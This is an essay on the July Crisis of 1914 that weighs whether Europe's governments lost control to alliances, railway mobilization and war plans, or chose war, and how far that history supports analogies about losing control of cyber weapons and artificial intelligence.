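# The outbreak of war in 1914 as an argument about losing control of technology

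## What happened in July 1914, and what it is used to argue

The First World War began in 1914, when a quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia grew in about five weeks into a war among most of Europe's great powers. Historians call those weeks the July Crisis. It began on 28 June, when a young Bosnian Serb shot the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne in Sarajevo, and ended on 4 August, when Britain declared war on Germany.

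People have argued ever since about who was to blame for the crisis and what kind of event it was. In one familiar account, nobody wanted the war, but alliances, railway timetables and military plans forced governments into it. Strategists have used that account to warn about nuclear weapons, cyber operations and artificial intelligence. *Crisis Instability and Preemption*, a 2017 chapter by the historian Francis Gavin, compares railways with cyber weapons. Gavin observes that American policymakers in a foreign crisis first cite the Munich Agreement of 1938, which gave Hitler part of Czechoslovakia, while scholars of international relations are more likely to cite July 1914. He also notes that historians agree on very little about the causes of the war, but that the facts of the crisis are well understood.

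### The alliances

Germany and Austria-Hungary had the closest tie. Under the Dual Alliance of 1879, Germany promised to fight if Russia attacked Austria-Hungary (Kronenbitter, 2019, *Alliance System 1914*). Austria-Hungary promised to fight if Russia attacked Germany, but owed only friendly neutrality if France alone attacked Germany. Italy joined them in the Triple Alliance of 1882. By 1914 neither country was sure that Italy would fight alongside them, and Italy stayed neutral when the war came.

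France and Russia completed a defensive alliance in 1894. It required both to mobilize all their forces immediately, without consulting each other first, if any member of the Triple Alliance mobilized. France would send 1.3 million men and Russia 700,000 or 800,000 against Germany, fast enough that it would have to fight in the east and the west at the same time.

Britain's position was much vaguer. It had settled colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907, and contemporaries called the three countries the Triple Entente, but Britain had not promised to fight for anyone. British and French officers had secretly planned how to send 100,000 to 120,000 British troops to the continent, and the cabinet learned of this only in 1912. No treaty obliged Russia to defend Serbia either, though Russia saw itself as the protector of the Slavic peoples.

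Under these arrangements, Europe had come through two crises over Morocco, one over Bosnia and two Balkan wars in the decade before 1914 without a general war. Kronenbitter points out that Germany held Austria-Hungary back in the winter of 1912–13. He thinks the danger in 1914 came less from rigid alliances than from doubt about whether they would hold, which made leaders more willing to take risks to keep their partners.

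### Mobilization and the German war plan

Mobilization meant calling up reservists and moving an army by rail to its positions for war. In peacetime the continental armies kept only some of their soldiers in uniform, so the reservists had to report, collect equipment and board trains. According to Britain's National Archives, each unit had to be ready at a fixed hour on a fixed day for a pre-arranged train. Planners had drawn up the timetables long before.

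The scale of mobilisation by rail in 1914 was new. European track tripled between 1870 and 1914, to 180,000 miles, according to the National Archives' *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914*. The most trains a double line could carry in a day rose from 12 in the Franco-Prussian War of 1870 to 60 by 1914. Planners calculated that Germany alone would need 20,800 trains to carry 2,070,000 men, 118,000 horses and 400,000 tonnes of materiel, according to Ham's *War by train timetable*.

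Mobilizations on this scale were hard to change once they had begun. They were also hard for a neighbor to ignore, since a country that waited while its enemy moved troops by rail risked defeat. Systems are called tightly coupled when their parts affect each other so fast that there is little time to intervene, and the mobilization plans of 1914 are a common example.

Germany's particular problem was that it might have to fight France and Russia together. Stein (2021), in *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)*, describes the plan that Alfred von Schlieffen, then chief of the German General Staff, wrote down in December 1905. Most of the army would first go west, passing around the French border fortresses through neutral Belgium and the Netherlands, and destroy the French army southwest of Paris about forty days after mobilizing. It would then turn east against Russia. Schlieffen put France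 first because geography made a quick victory look possible only there.

Schlieffen's plan depended on Russia being slow. He assumed that Russia would need at least six weeks to mobilize and attack, according to Amanda Onion, writing for History.com. The plan allowed forty days to defeat France, which left as little as two days to spare. Each day that Russia mobilized while Germany waited reduced the time Germany had to defeat France.

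Schlieffen's successor, Helmuth von Moltke the Younger, tightened the timetable by dropping the march through the Netherlands. The advance now had to pass through a narrow corridor, so German troops had to seize the Belgian fortress of Liège very early in the campaign. Stein notes that this left even less room for diplomacy. In 1913 Moltke also cancelled the alternative plan to deploy most of the army in the east. From then on, Germany could not in practice fight Russia without first fighting France, even over a quarrel in which France had no direct stake.

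From about 1910, German intelligence noticed that Russia was getting faster at mobilizing. The General Staff calculated that by 1917 at the latest Russia would be too strong for Germany to have much chance of winning. In December 1912, Moltke said of a future war, "the sooner, the better".

### From Sarajevo to general war

Gavrilo Princip, aged nineteen, killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand and his wife Sophie on 28 June. The fullest short account of what followed is the historian Annika Mombauer's *July Crisis 1914*, in the online encyclopedia 1914-1918-Online. She writes that the head of Serbian military intelligence was behind the plot, although the Serbian government had not approved it. In Vienna, the chief of the general staff demanded war on Serbia the day after the assassination, but the foreign minister, Leopold von Berchtold, first wanted to know what Germany would do.

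On 5 July an Austro-Hungarian envoy, Count Hoyos, arrived in Berlin, and Kaiser Wilhelm II assured Austria-Hungary's ambassador of Germany's full support, even if a war with Russia resulted. The Open University's *The July Crisis*, like most accounts, calls this promise the "blank cheque". Two days later Austria-Hungary's ministers met. Berchtold, the foreign minister, told them that a war with Serbia could lead to one with Russia, and they decided to provoke the war with Serbia by issuing an ultimatum. Only the Hungarian prime minister, István Tisza, disagreed.

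Austria-Hungary's leaders then waited more than two weeks, partly because many soldiers were at home on leave for the harvest. The French president was also about to visit St. Petersburg, from 21 to 23 July, and Vienna did not want the French and Russian leaders to be together when the news arrived.

The ultimatum reached Belgrade at 6 p.m. on 23 July and gave Serbia 48 hours to reply. Among other things, it demanded that Serbia suppress hostile publications, dismiss officers who had spread propaganda against Austria-Hungary, and accept Austro-Hungarian involvement in putting down subversive movements on Serbian soil. Serbia agreed to almost everything, but Austria-Hungary still broke off relations.

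The remaining dates come mostly from the chronologies in LibreTexts' *July Crisis* and Perlego.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 July | Russia begins preparatory military measures. Britain proposes a conference, which Vienna does not take up. |
| 28 July | Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia. Wilhelm II suggests that it halt in Belgrade. |
| 29 July | Austria-Hungary bombards Belgrade. |
| 29–30 July | The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, tries for the first time to restrain Austria-Hungary. |
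| 30 July | Tsar Nicholas II authorizes Russian general mobilization for the next day. |
| 31 July | Russia mobilizes. Germany demands that it stop. |
| 1 August | Germany declares war on Russia. Germany and France order general mobilization. |
| 2 August | German troops enter Luxembourg. Germany sends Belgium an ultimatum. |
| 3 August | Germany declares war on France. |
| 4 August | Germany invades Belgium. Britain declares war on Germany. |

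Accounts differ on when Russia's partial mobilization began. *Germany Military Railways At War*, a military history, dates the order to 29 July, while LibreTexts gives 26 July.

Germany's war plan explains the odd order of events in the last few days. Russia mobilized over Serbia, and within four days German armies were marching into Belgium, because Germany's only detailed plan for fighting Russia began with an attack on France through Belgium. The invasion of Belgium in turn gave a divided British cabinet its reason to enter the war. Austria-Hungary, whose quarrel with Serbia had started the crisis, did not declare war on Russia until 6 August.

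### The argument from 1914

The argument that people draw from these events goes roughly like this:

1. No government wanted a general European war in July 1914.
2. The military system of the time, meaning the alliances, the mobilization plans and the railways that served them, carried governments into one anyway.
3. Advanced technology resembles that system in the ways that mattered.
4. So people may lose control of advanced technology too.

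Gavin explains how the second premise would work. Each general staff expected to gain by moving first, so each had a reason to mobilize as soon as war looked likely. Mobilization left less time for negotiation, and the trains were hard to turn back once they were running. The conflict escalated, meaning that its scale or stakes rose, whether or not anyone intended it. For the third premise, he argues that cyber operations, like railways before them, shorten the time leaders have to decide, while the institutions in which they decide stay much the same.

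Either premise can be false on its own. If some governments wanted the war, or knowingly accepted it, historians don't need a system beyond governments' control to explain it. Even if governments did lose control of the system, that is little evidence about a new technology unless it works similarly.

Much also depends on the word "wanted". An inadvertent war results from deliberate acts by people who did not want or expect that war. For example, a government might send troops to punish a small neighbor and end up fighting the neighbor's powerful ally. An accidental war starts with a malfunction, a false alarm or an unauthorized act, such as a border patrol opening fire without orders. According to 1914-1918-Online, the French government pulled its troops ten kilometers back from the frontier in 1914, partly to avoid an accidental war and partly to show Britain that France was not the aggressor.

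A government starts a preventive war because it expects the balance of power to shift against it. Berchtold reasoned this way on 7 July, when he urged his colleagues to get ahead of their enemies with "a timely reckoning with Serbia". A government strikes preemptively because an enemy attack seems imminent. German planners had both worries. They expected Russia to be stronger by 1917, and they feared that in any given week it might get a head start in mobilizing.

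Writers use these words differently. Scheideler (2013), in *Inadvertent War*, applies "inadvertent" to wars that follow a crisis although neither side wanted war. MIT Center for International Studies' *Wars Are Not Accidents* calls truly inadvertent wars rare because few wars have broken out without policymakers' authorization. But leaders can authorize a war that none of them wanted, so the two definitions can classify 1914 differently. RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a study of escalation with cases from the First World War onward, avoids some of the confusion by treating deliberate, accidental and inadvertent escalation as separate mechanisms, as the summary in Small Wars Journal shows.

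"Control", in the conclusion, is just as slippery. It can mean at least three things:

- Leaders lose control of a crisis when they can no longer stop a confrontation from growing, though people still make the decisions. An example would be a chancellor who urges restraint on an ally whose guns are already firing.
- Rivals lose control of a competition when each adopts something that all would prefer none had adopted. Several armies might each speed up mobilization because the others have, and leave everybody with less time to think.
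- People lose control of a machine when a technical system acts against the instructions or intentions of those responsible for it, as with an automatic gun that keeps firing after its crew has ordered it to stop.

The MIT Center for International Studies describes the fear that incidents at sea or in the air will build up until governments stumble into a war. This is a fear of losing control of a crisis, whereas warnings about artificial intelligence are often about losing control of the machine itself. Anyone who uses the July Crisis to warn about a machine that people can't control needs a further argument to connect the two.

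Historians have disputed the first two premises since the war began. Another 1914-1918-Online article, on the century of debate over the war's origins, describes each consensus as fragile and short-lived. Herwig (2011), in *“Military Doomsday Machine”?*, argues that small groups of men in each capital chose war deliberately and for instrumental reasons, and that they recognized the hazards in every case. Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2017), in *New Light on 1914?*, disagree among themselves about whether Germany alone was thinking in terms of preventive war or whether Russia and France were too. Others doubt the third premise, including some who find the comparison useful. Gavin, after going through the similarities between railways and cyber weapons one by one, calls the analogy "at best, an imperfect fit".

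## The case that governments lost control in 1914

David Lloyd George sat in the British cabinet in July 1914 and was prime minister from 1916 to 1922. In his *War Memoirs*, which began to appear in 1933, he wrote that the nations "slithered over the brink into the boiling cauldron of war". He had already told an audience in 1920 that nobody at the head of affairs quite meant war, and that they had stumbled into it. His testimony has some weight because he saw one of the governments from the inside, but it also suited him, since the ministers of 1914 would bear little blame for a war they had stumbled into.

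### Shared blame between the wars

The idea suited many other people too. Article 231 of the Treaty of Versailles (1919) required Germany to accept that it and its allies were responsible for the losses their aggression had caused. Germans took this as a verdict of guilt and as the moral basis for the reparation payments the treaty demanded. The German foreign ministry set up an office to contest the verdict, and the office subsidized research and publications that spread the blame more widely. If every government had blundered into the war, there was less reason to keep Germany disarmed and paying reparations. In Britain the idea appealed to people who wanted to soften the treaty and trade with Germany again.

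The political scientist Stephen Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive*, thinks the German campaign worked for years partly because the provocations and responses that began the war followed each other so quickly. This made it easy for propagandists to misdescribe them and for gullible historians to believe the propaganda. But the idea that governments lost control isn't wrong just because it was useful propaganda, and serious historians held it too.

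The American historian Sidney Fay gave this case its scholarly form in *The Origins of the World War* (1928). Fay concluded that no power had wanted a European war and that the Versailles verdict was unsound. He called the system of secret alliances the greatest single underlying cause. Van Evera's lecture notes, *The Origins of the First World War, Part I*, also trace to Fay the list of causes that many students still learn: militarism, alliances, imperialism and nationalism. Fay still put the main responsibility on Austria-Hungary and Russia.

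Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August* (1962), a popular history that President Kennedy read, shifted the emphasis from alliances to general staffs. In her account, the heads of government became frightened at the last moment and tried to back away, but "the pull of military schedules" dragged them forward.

The British historian A.J.P. Taylor took this argument furthest. He wrote in 1963 that railway timetables imposed the war on Europe's statesmen, and in 1969 he expanded the idea into a book, *War by Timetable*. Taylor thought each government had meant its plans for rapid mobilization to deter the others. All the plans depended on trains, and once one country started mobilizing, the others dared not wait. But his argument is narrower than his title suggests. He held that only Germany's plan led directly from mobilization to fighting, while the other powers could mobilize and then wait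 behind their frontiers. If so, the timetables of Russia, France and Austria-Hungary could not have started a war by themselves.

### How the crisis could have run away

In the terms of the argument from 1914, these writers describe leaders losing control of a crisis. Their case depends on several things going wrong together, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

Russia provides the best example of a rigid plan. On 28 July its leaders announced that they would mobilize the next day against Austria-Hungary alone, to warn it off Serbia without threatening Germany. Their generals explained only afterwards that no plan for a partial mobilization existed. It would have to be improvised, and it would disrupt the railway timetables so badly that Russia could not properly mobilize against Germany afterwards. The chief of staff, General Yanushkevich, told the foreign minister,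 Sergei Sazonov, that a general mobilization could not follow a partial one. Sazonov and the tsar then had to choose between general mobilization and backing down completely, and on 30 July they chose general mobilization.

Van Evera believes that military conditions did much to cause the war, but he thinks people make too much of this seemingly clear case of technical arrangements taking a decision away from politicians. By his reading of the evidence, Germany decided to attack when it learned of Russia's partial mobilization, before it knew of the general one, so a perfectly flexible Russian plan might have changed nothing. He also suspects that Russian officers exaggerated the difficulties of partial mobilization, and that the plan was rigid because they preferred it that way. They expected Germany to join any war between Russia and Austria-Hungary, so they thought a partial mobilization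 dangerous, and a plan for one might have tempted the civilians to use it.

The next step in the argument is the advantage of mobilizing first. Van Evera says the temptation to preempt depends on three things: how far a country can prepare in secret, how much a secret start changes the ratio of forces, and how much territory that change lets it take or hold. Leaders in 1914 thought all three were large. Joseph Joffre, the French chief of staff, warned his government that France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed calling up reservists. Bethmann Hollweg said that if Germany fell behind, East and West Prussia, and perhaps Posen and Silesia, would be at Russia's mercy.

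They also thought they could hide what they were doing, or that their enemies could. In 1912 Austria-Hungary had mobilized troops in Galicia, next to the Russian border, without Russian intelligence noticing, and the Russian army was determined not to be caught unaware again. Sazonov hoped to keep the general mobilization of 1914 secret. According to one story, the German ambassador astonished the Russian foreign ministry by arriving the next morning with one of the red posters announcing it.

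In practice, governments noticed signs of most secret preparations within 6 to 18 hours and decided how to respond within a day or two. Van Evera calculates that a country could gain two to four days at most by going first. At Joffre's rate, this would be worth 20 to 48 miles of territory. The Prussian war minister, Erich von Falkenhayn, argued for haste at other times, but at one point he thought Germany could safely mobilize two or three days after Russia because it would still finish sooner.

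Van Evera counts five moves in 1914 as possible preemption. Russia, France and Germany tried to conceal four of them: Russia's early preparations and its general mobilization, France's early preparations, and Germany's attack on Liège. Russia announced the fifth, its partial mobilization. Van Evera concludes that the war was preemptive only "in some modest measure", a much weaker claim than the popular story that armies raced to mobilize first. Still, his *Causes of War* (1999) lists 1914 among seven major wars since 1740 that real or imagined advantages of moving first may have helped to cause.

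Each country's preparations then set off the next country's. Russia and France began theirs on 25 July, after Austria-Hungary's ultimatum to Serbia. Germany detected the Russian measures within about two days and took precautions. French and Russian officials overestimated those precautions and prepared further, and so on. Such a sequence can continue for some time without fighting if each army is willing to mobilize and wait.

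Germany's army could not mobilize without starting a war. Its plan required special units to enter Luxembourg and Belgium as soon as the government ordered mobilization, long before the main army was ready. The fortress of Liège controlled a railway junction whose bridges and tunnels the advance needed intact. Given time, the Belgians would strengthen Liège and might blow up the bridges, so the attack had to be a surprise. Any other country's mobilization that eventually forced Germany to mobilize would therefore lead to war.

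This left very little time for diplomacy. The British foreign office had seen no urgent problem in Europe on 6 July, and Britain was at war twelve days after the ultimatum to Serbia. Van Evera estimates that Germany's one real effort to restrain Austria-Hungary lasted about ten hours, from 2:55 a.m. to 1 p.m. on 30 July. French messages urging Russia to show restraint arrived that day, too late to affect the decision.

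But the railways were only part of the reason for the hurry. Germany and Austria-Hungary also deliberately limited the time other governments had to negotiate. They had planned to present Europe with a fait accompli, a sudden act that others must either accept or fight over. They kept the ultimatum to Serbia secret until 23 July, and by a German diplomat's account, Austria-Hungary declared war on the 28th to forestall mediation.

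Finally, civilians did not know their own generals' plans. German officers kept the plan to attack Liège so secret that Bethmann Hollweg learned of it only on 31 July. Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the navy, and possibly the Kaiser did not know of it either. The German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, assured Russia that Germany would tolerate a partial mobilization. Sir Edward Grey, his British counterpart, thought talks could continue after the armies mobilized, so he did not press Russia hard to hold back. Germany's ultimatum to Russia did not explain that, for Germany, mobilizing meant starting a war.

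This is probably the most convincing part of the case, since a leader can hardly control a plan whose contents he doesn't know. But leaders who didn't know about the Liège plan could still understand the danger. Bethmann Hollweg had said that if Russia mobilized, Germany would have to strike at once to have any chance of winning. The historian Marc Trachtenberg argues that the civilians understood very well what mobilization meant.

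### The cult of the offensive

According to Van Evera, Europeans thought a lead of two days could decide a war among countries of tens of millions of people because they wrongly believed that attackers had a large advantage. He calls this belief the "cult of the offensive", a phrase from Joffre's memoirs, and thinks it was a principal cause of the war.

His examples include Joffre, who declared in 1912 that the French army no longer knew any law but the offensive, and a British general who thought attack would win "as sure as there is a sun in the heavens". Even in Belgium, a small neutral country, some officers wanted to attack. French and British officers believed that attacking raised morale and that high morale could overcome modern firepower.

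Ferdinand Foch, later the supreme Allied commander, thought he could prove mathematically that better guns helped the attacker. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If everyone has a weapon that fires ten times a minute, the attackers' surplus rises to 10,000. The subtraction is correct, but the ratio is still two to one, and Foch left out that the defenders are lying in a trench while the attackers walk towards them across a field.

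The advantage had in fact shifted to the defender. Accurate repeating rifles, machine guns, barbed wire and trenches all made it harder to take a defended position. Van Evera (1998) explains in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* that railways also helped the defender. An army on its own soil could send reinforcements by train to any point under attack. The invader could not easily use the same lines, because the defenders destroyed track as they retreated and because gauges differed between countries. By this account, the railways that supposedly carried Europe into war were one of the best reasons not to start it. Soldiers could have learned much of this from the American Civil War, the Boer War and the Russo-Japanese War.

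Van Evera uses a calculation to show why the belief mattered so much. Suppose a surprise move turns one side's inferiority of 1 to 2 into a superiority of 2 to 1. If attackers need an advantage of 3 to 1 to conquer, neither side can conquer the other before or after the move, so the surprise achieves little. If they need only 1.5 to 1, the surprise lets a side that could have been conquered conquer its opponent instead.

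In the 1984 article he derives five dangers from a belief in easy conquest, and finds each of them in 1914:

1. Governments become more aggressive, because expansion looks cheap and their own borders look unsafe. They also cling to their allies. Bethmann Hollweg wondered whether to plant trees on his estate near Berlin, since the Russians would be there in a few years anyway.
2. Moving first seems to bring a larger reward, so preemption is more tempting.
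3. Any shift in military strength looks like a matter of survival, which encourages preventive war. Russia's plan to enlarge its peacetime army by 40 percent over four years lay behind the German generals' fear of 1917.
4. Governments gamble on faits accomplis, and others react to them more violently. Sazonov feared that if Austria-Hungary swallowed Serbia, Germany would end up on the Black Sea.
5. Governments keep tighter secrets, as the Germans did over Liège, so other people's mistakes become more likely and harder to correct.

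Van Evera argues that if Europe's leaders had understood how strong the defence was, armies could have mobilized and then stayed in their own trenches, and the quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia would probably have been minor and soon forgotten.

That is a very large claim to rest on one crisis. In the 1998 article, Van Evera expands the five dangers to ten and compares eight periods of European history from the 1700s to the 1990s. He finds that war among the great powers correlated closely with how easy leaders believed conquest was, but only loosely with how easy it actually was. His main example is 1890 to 1918, when conquest was hard, leaders thought it was easy, and there was a great deal of war. The weakness of this test is that he scored the periods himself, from histories written by people who knew when the wars had happened. He concedes that the data are sketchy.

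In *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon calls the support for the general theory "decidedly mixed". He notes in its favor that the great powers have not fought each other since they acquired nuclear weapons, and that neighbors fight much more often than distant countries do. But he points out that easy conquest ought to make governments more careful, since a country that goes to war might lose everything. Van Evera accepts the logic but replies that very few policymakers have ever reasoned that way.

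The cult of the offensive is also difficult to use as evidence of lost control, because Van Evera says his argument holds whether Germany's aims in 1914 were very aggressive or fairly modest. If they were modest, the cult helps to explain how governments lost control of the crisis, but if they were aggressive, it helps to explain why German leaders thought a war was worth starting. In the second case, the leaders would have been wrong to expect an easy victory but still in control of the decision to attack.

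### Allies as a reason to attack

In *1914 Revisited*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (1986) agrees that all the war plans of 1914 relied on massive, rapid attacks that left no time for diplomacy, and that people saw great advantages in striking first. But he argues that governments needed offensive armies to protect their allies, and would have wanted them even without a cult of the offensive.

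An army that could only defend its own territory could not help an ally on the other side of the enemy. If France had adopted a purely defensive plan, which looks sensible in hindsight, Germany could have left a small force in the west and sent most of its army against Russia. With so many more troops there, Germany might have won even if defenders generally had the advantage, and France would then have faced Germany alone. France therefore had to be able to attack Germany to help Russia, Russia had to be able to attack Germany to help France, and Germany had to be able to attack Russia to save Austria-Hungary.

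Sagan also suspects that critics judge the German plan with hindsight, because they know it led to stalemate on the Western Front. A German victory in 1914 was not obviously impossible. Van Evera himself writes that the plan came close to success, although he attributes this to the equally foolish French decision to attack in Alsace-Lorraine.

Events give Sagan some support. In August 1914 Russia invaded East Prussia before its army was fully ready, largely to relieve France. The invasion ended in disaster, but it led Moltke to take two army corps out of the advance on Paris and send them east. Attackers also did much better in the east than in the west, as when Germany, Austria-Hungary and Bulgaria overran Serbia in 1915.

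*International Security*, the journal that published both articles, later ran an exchange between Sagan and Jack Snyder, another political scientist who had written about the cult (it is listed in the Belfer Center's contents for a later collection). In 1998, Van Evera took up the point about allies. He grants that peaceful countries often need offensive forces to defend others, as France did in 1938 and 1939 if it was going to help Czechoslovakia or Poland against Hitler. But he thinks that offensive forces usually create more dangers than they prevent, and his account of 1914 reverses Sagan's order of cause and effect.

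Van Evera says that the alliances Bismarck built in the 1880s applied only if somebody attacked a member. A government in such an alliance can warn a reckless partner that it will get no help if it starts the fight. This warning became hard to give as belief in the offensive spread. Russia's way of defending itself was to attack, so it had no purely defensive precautions that Britain and France could ask it to take. They also thought that they would be next if Russia fell. They therefore backed Russia without conditions. On this view, belief in the offensive created the unconditional commitments that Sagan uses to explain the offensive plans.

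Both men are probably partly right. Even if every general in Europe had understood machine guns, France would have had good reason to worry about a Russian defeat, because Germany could concentrate its army against one enemy at a time. This explains why France wanted some ability to attack, but not Foch's arithmetic or why French officers expected morale to beat firepower. Sagan's argument is more troubling for the question of control, because better information might have corrected a false belief about machine guns but would not have removed Russia's need to help France quickly.

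### The Kaiser and Moltke on 1 August

Late in the afternoon of 1 August, Wilhelm II had just signed the order for general mobilization in Berlin when a telegram arrived from Prince Lichnowsky, his ambassador in London. Lichnowsky reported that Grey had suggested Britain might stay neutral, and guarantee that France would too, if Germany did not attack France. The Kaiser was delighted. He believed Germany would now have to fight only Russia, and he told Moltke to send the whole army east.

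Moltke refused. In Tuchman's version, which Van Evera quotes, he answered that "the deployment of millions cannot be improvised" and that if the Kaiser insisted, he would have a disorganized mob with no supplies. The Kaiser replied bitterly that Moltke's uncle, the victor of 1870, would have given him a different answer. As a compromise, they agreed that the army would assemble in the west as planned and that large forces might move east later.

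Meanwhile the Kaiser ordered the division about to enter Luxembourg to halt. Some soldiers had already crossed the border and taken a railway station, and a second party drove up shortly afterwards to tell them it had been a mistake. Late that night a telegram from King George V made clear that Lichnowsky had misunderstood Grey and that there was no British offer. The Kaiser told Moltke he could do as he liked, and the invasion went ahead.

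People often tell this story as if the Kaiser had tried to turn his army around and found that it could not be done. One of the army's own railway experts, General Hermann von Staab, disagreed. When Moltke's memoirs appeared after the war, Staab took them as an insult to the General Staff's railway department, and in 1925 he published a book of charts and timetables to prove Moltke wrong. According to Tuchman, Staab calculated that if the order had come on 1 August, the railways could have put four of Germany's seven western armies on the Russian front by 15 August and left three to defend the west.

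Staab had his department's reputation to defend, and he had years to work out what his colleagues would have had to improvise overnight. His timetable was never tested in a real mobilization. The railways were also only part of Moltke's objection. The armies would have arrived in the east without prepared supplies or a plan for what to do next, while France mobilized behind them. Turning east could therefore have been very dangerous even if Moltke was wrong about the railways. Van Evera notes, however, that many writers besides Staab think German soldiers exaggerated the difficulty.

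Whichever man was right about the trains, the main obstacle to the Kaiser sending the army east on 1 August 1914 was Moltke's decision the year before to cancel the plan for it. Commanders still controlled the equipment. Soldiers stopped at the Luxembourg border when the Kaiser told them to, and went forward again when he changed his mind. Later that month Moltke sent two corps to East Prussia by rail.

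The Kaiser's staff had prepared no alternative, and he did not know enough to argue with an expert who said there was none. This was a real loss of control, but over his own general staff rather than over technology.

The Kaiser was not trying to stop the war either. Germany declared war on Russia that evening, while he still believed in the British offer. If Moltke had obeyed him, the trains would have taken the army to fight in Poland.

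## The case that leaders chose war or knowingly risked it

The argument from 1914 assumes that no government wanted a general war and that the military system forced them all into one. Many historians reject one of these assumptions. Some think Germany wanted the war. Others think nobody set out to start one, but several governments saw the danger clearly and went ahead anyway. On either view, leaders made their own reckless or ruthless decisions in 1914.

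### Fritz Fischer's case against Germany

Fritz Fischer, a historian at Hamburg, spent the late 1950s reading German government records that the Allies had seized in 1945 and only recently returned. In *Griff nach der Weltmacht* (1961, in English *Germany's Aims in the First World War*) he argued that German leaders bore a substantial share of the responsibility. In *Krieg der Illusionen* (1969, *War of Illusions*) he went much further, arguing that the German government decided in early July 1914 to use the assassination to start a war against France and Russia, expected to win it, and spent the rest of the month making Russia look like the aggressor.

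Fischer traced the decision back to a meeting on 8 December 1912, which historians call the War Council. Moltke called there for war "the sooner, the better". Tirpitz asked for a delay of eighteen months, which would run to June 1914, so that the navy could widen the Kiel Canal for its newest battleships and prepare a submarine base.

The books caused an uproar in West Germany. The government withdrew its funding for Fischer's American lecture tour in 1964, and leading American historians had to find him another sponsor. His conclusions later became something close to orthodoxy in the English-speaking world.

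For the forum that Jervis and colleagues published in 2017, Marc Trachtenberg checked Fischer's footnotes and found that several did not support his claims. The worst concerns a speech by Bethmann Hollweg to the Prussian ministers on 30 July. Fischer quoted the chancellor as admitting that Russia's mobilization was not like a western one and that Austria-Hungary had forced Russia into it. If Bethmann Hollweg believed this about Russia's general mobilization, then Germany was only using it as an excuse to attack. But Berlin did not hear of the general mobilization until the next morning, so he must have meant the partial one against Austria-Hungary. He was also repeating, almost word for word, what Sazonov had told the German ambassador the day before, rather than giving his own opinion. Other historians had taken the quotation from Fischer and based arguments on it.

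Stephen Schuker, a historian at the University of Virginia, defends Fischer in the same forum. He points out that Fischer worked through a huge number of papers with very little help, and that the English editions are a third shorter than the German ones, so some of the slips may come from cutting or translation. This defense doesn't resolve the problem with the speech of 30 July, which is about which mobilization the chancellor meant.

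Schuker's case is stronger on a letter Jagow wrote to Lichnowsky on 18 July. In Fischer's paraphrase, Jagow says that a struggle between Teuton and Slav was bound to come and that this was the best moment for it. Trachtenberg found no such struggle in the letter. Jagow argued that Russia wasn't ready to fight, so it would probably keep out and the war could stay in the Balkans. Schuker replies that Jagow also wrote that he did not want a preventive war, but that Germany must not flinch if the chance of a fight came up. Both read the letter correctly. Jagow hoped Russia would stay out but was prepared to fight if it didn't, which suggests he was knowingly risking a wider war rather than planning one.

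Two of Fischer's larger claims have few defenders left. Almost all historians have given up the idea that the War Council decided on war, and in 1988 Fischer denied ever saying so. He had also argued that Germany's ruling classes hoped a successful war would hold back the socialists at home. But in June 1914 Bethmann Hollweg expected a world war to strengthen the Social Democrats and perhaps bring down some monarchies.

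### Did Germany prefer a general war?

The political scientist Dale Copeland keeps Fischer's conclusion but drops his argument about domestic politics. In his contribution to the forum by Jervis and colleagues, Copeland asks how each government ranked the possible outcomes. He thinks historians are asking the wrong question when they ask who was willing to fight, because every great power was willing by August.

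| Whose preferences | Order, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| Germany, as Copeland understands Trachtenberg | War in the Balkans only; negotiated peace; status quo; continental war with allies; continental war without allies |
| Germany, in Copeland's own view | Continental war with allies; war in the Balkans only; negotiated peace; status quo; continental war without allies |
| France, in Copeland's own view | Status quo; negotiated peace; continental war with allies; continental war without allies |

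Game theorists call the top row "chicken", after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but both would rather swerve than crash. A crisis between governments with these preferences can escalate beyond their control. In the middle row, Germany would rather fight than back down, a preference game theorists call "deadlock". If Copeland is right that Germany had this preference, slower trains and better telegrams would not have prevented war in 1914.

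He has three main pieces of evidence, and they are not equally good.

The first argument is that Germany had behaved differently eighteen months earlier. From December 1912 to March 1913, during the First Balkan War, Austria-Hungary and Russia both kept mobilized forces on their common border, but Germany did not mobilize. On 10 February 1913 Bethmann Hollweg and Moltke each wrote to Vienna urging restraint. The chancellor warned that Russia could hardly stand by if Austria-Hungary attacked Serbia, and added that it would be a great mistake to force matters when better conditions might be on the way. In July 1914 Germany pushed Austria-Hungary to act instead of restraining it. Whatever this shows about German motives, the earlier standoff counts against the view that mobilizations cause wars by themselves.

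Copeland's second piece of evidence is the diary of Kurt Riezler, secretary to Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg. On 8 July Bethmann Hollweg told Riezler that Germany had a prospect of winning if war came from the east. If war did not come, because the tsar or the French wanted peace, Germany "still" had the prospect of splitting the Entente. Copeland takes "still" to mean that peace was the second-best outcome. He may be right, but a single adverb is weak evidence.

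Copeland's third piece of evidence is that Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August, weeks before it expected to do any serious fighting in the east. The civilian leaders told no general except Moltke that the declaration was coming. Copeland thinks they wanted to prevent a last-minute deal between Russia and Austria-Hungary. Bethmann Hollweg said that international law required a declaration, but this is hard to believe because his government was about to invade Belgium. Copeland also cites a German official who admitted on 31 July that Berlin's only fear was that Russia would back down. The British ambassador in St Petersburg heard of this remark through a neutral diplomat and published it in his memoirs. And when the Kaiser stopped the advance in the west on 1 August, an admiral heard Moltke complain that all they needed now was for Russia to back out too. Moltke may have been venting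 his anger rather than stating policy, since the Kaiser had just halted the plan he had spent years preparing.

The declaration is hard to explain away, but there is evidence against Copeland too. According to a diary entry on the meeting of 5 July, the Kaiser's circle thought Russia would stay out if Austria-Hungary moved quickly. Trachtenberg says most historians now accept that German leaders believed, at least early in the crisis, that they could keep the war local. He also discounts the letter of February 1913, because Bethmann Hollweg wanted to hold Austria-Hungary back at the time and so had good reason to play up the danger from Russia.

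### Did German planners expect an easy war?

Van Evera (1984) argues that Europeans expected short, decisive wars, and quotes Bethmann Hollweg's phrase "brief storm". If German leaders expected a long and terrible war instead, a mistaken faith in the offensive can't explain why they fought.

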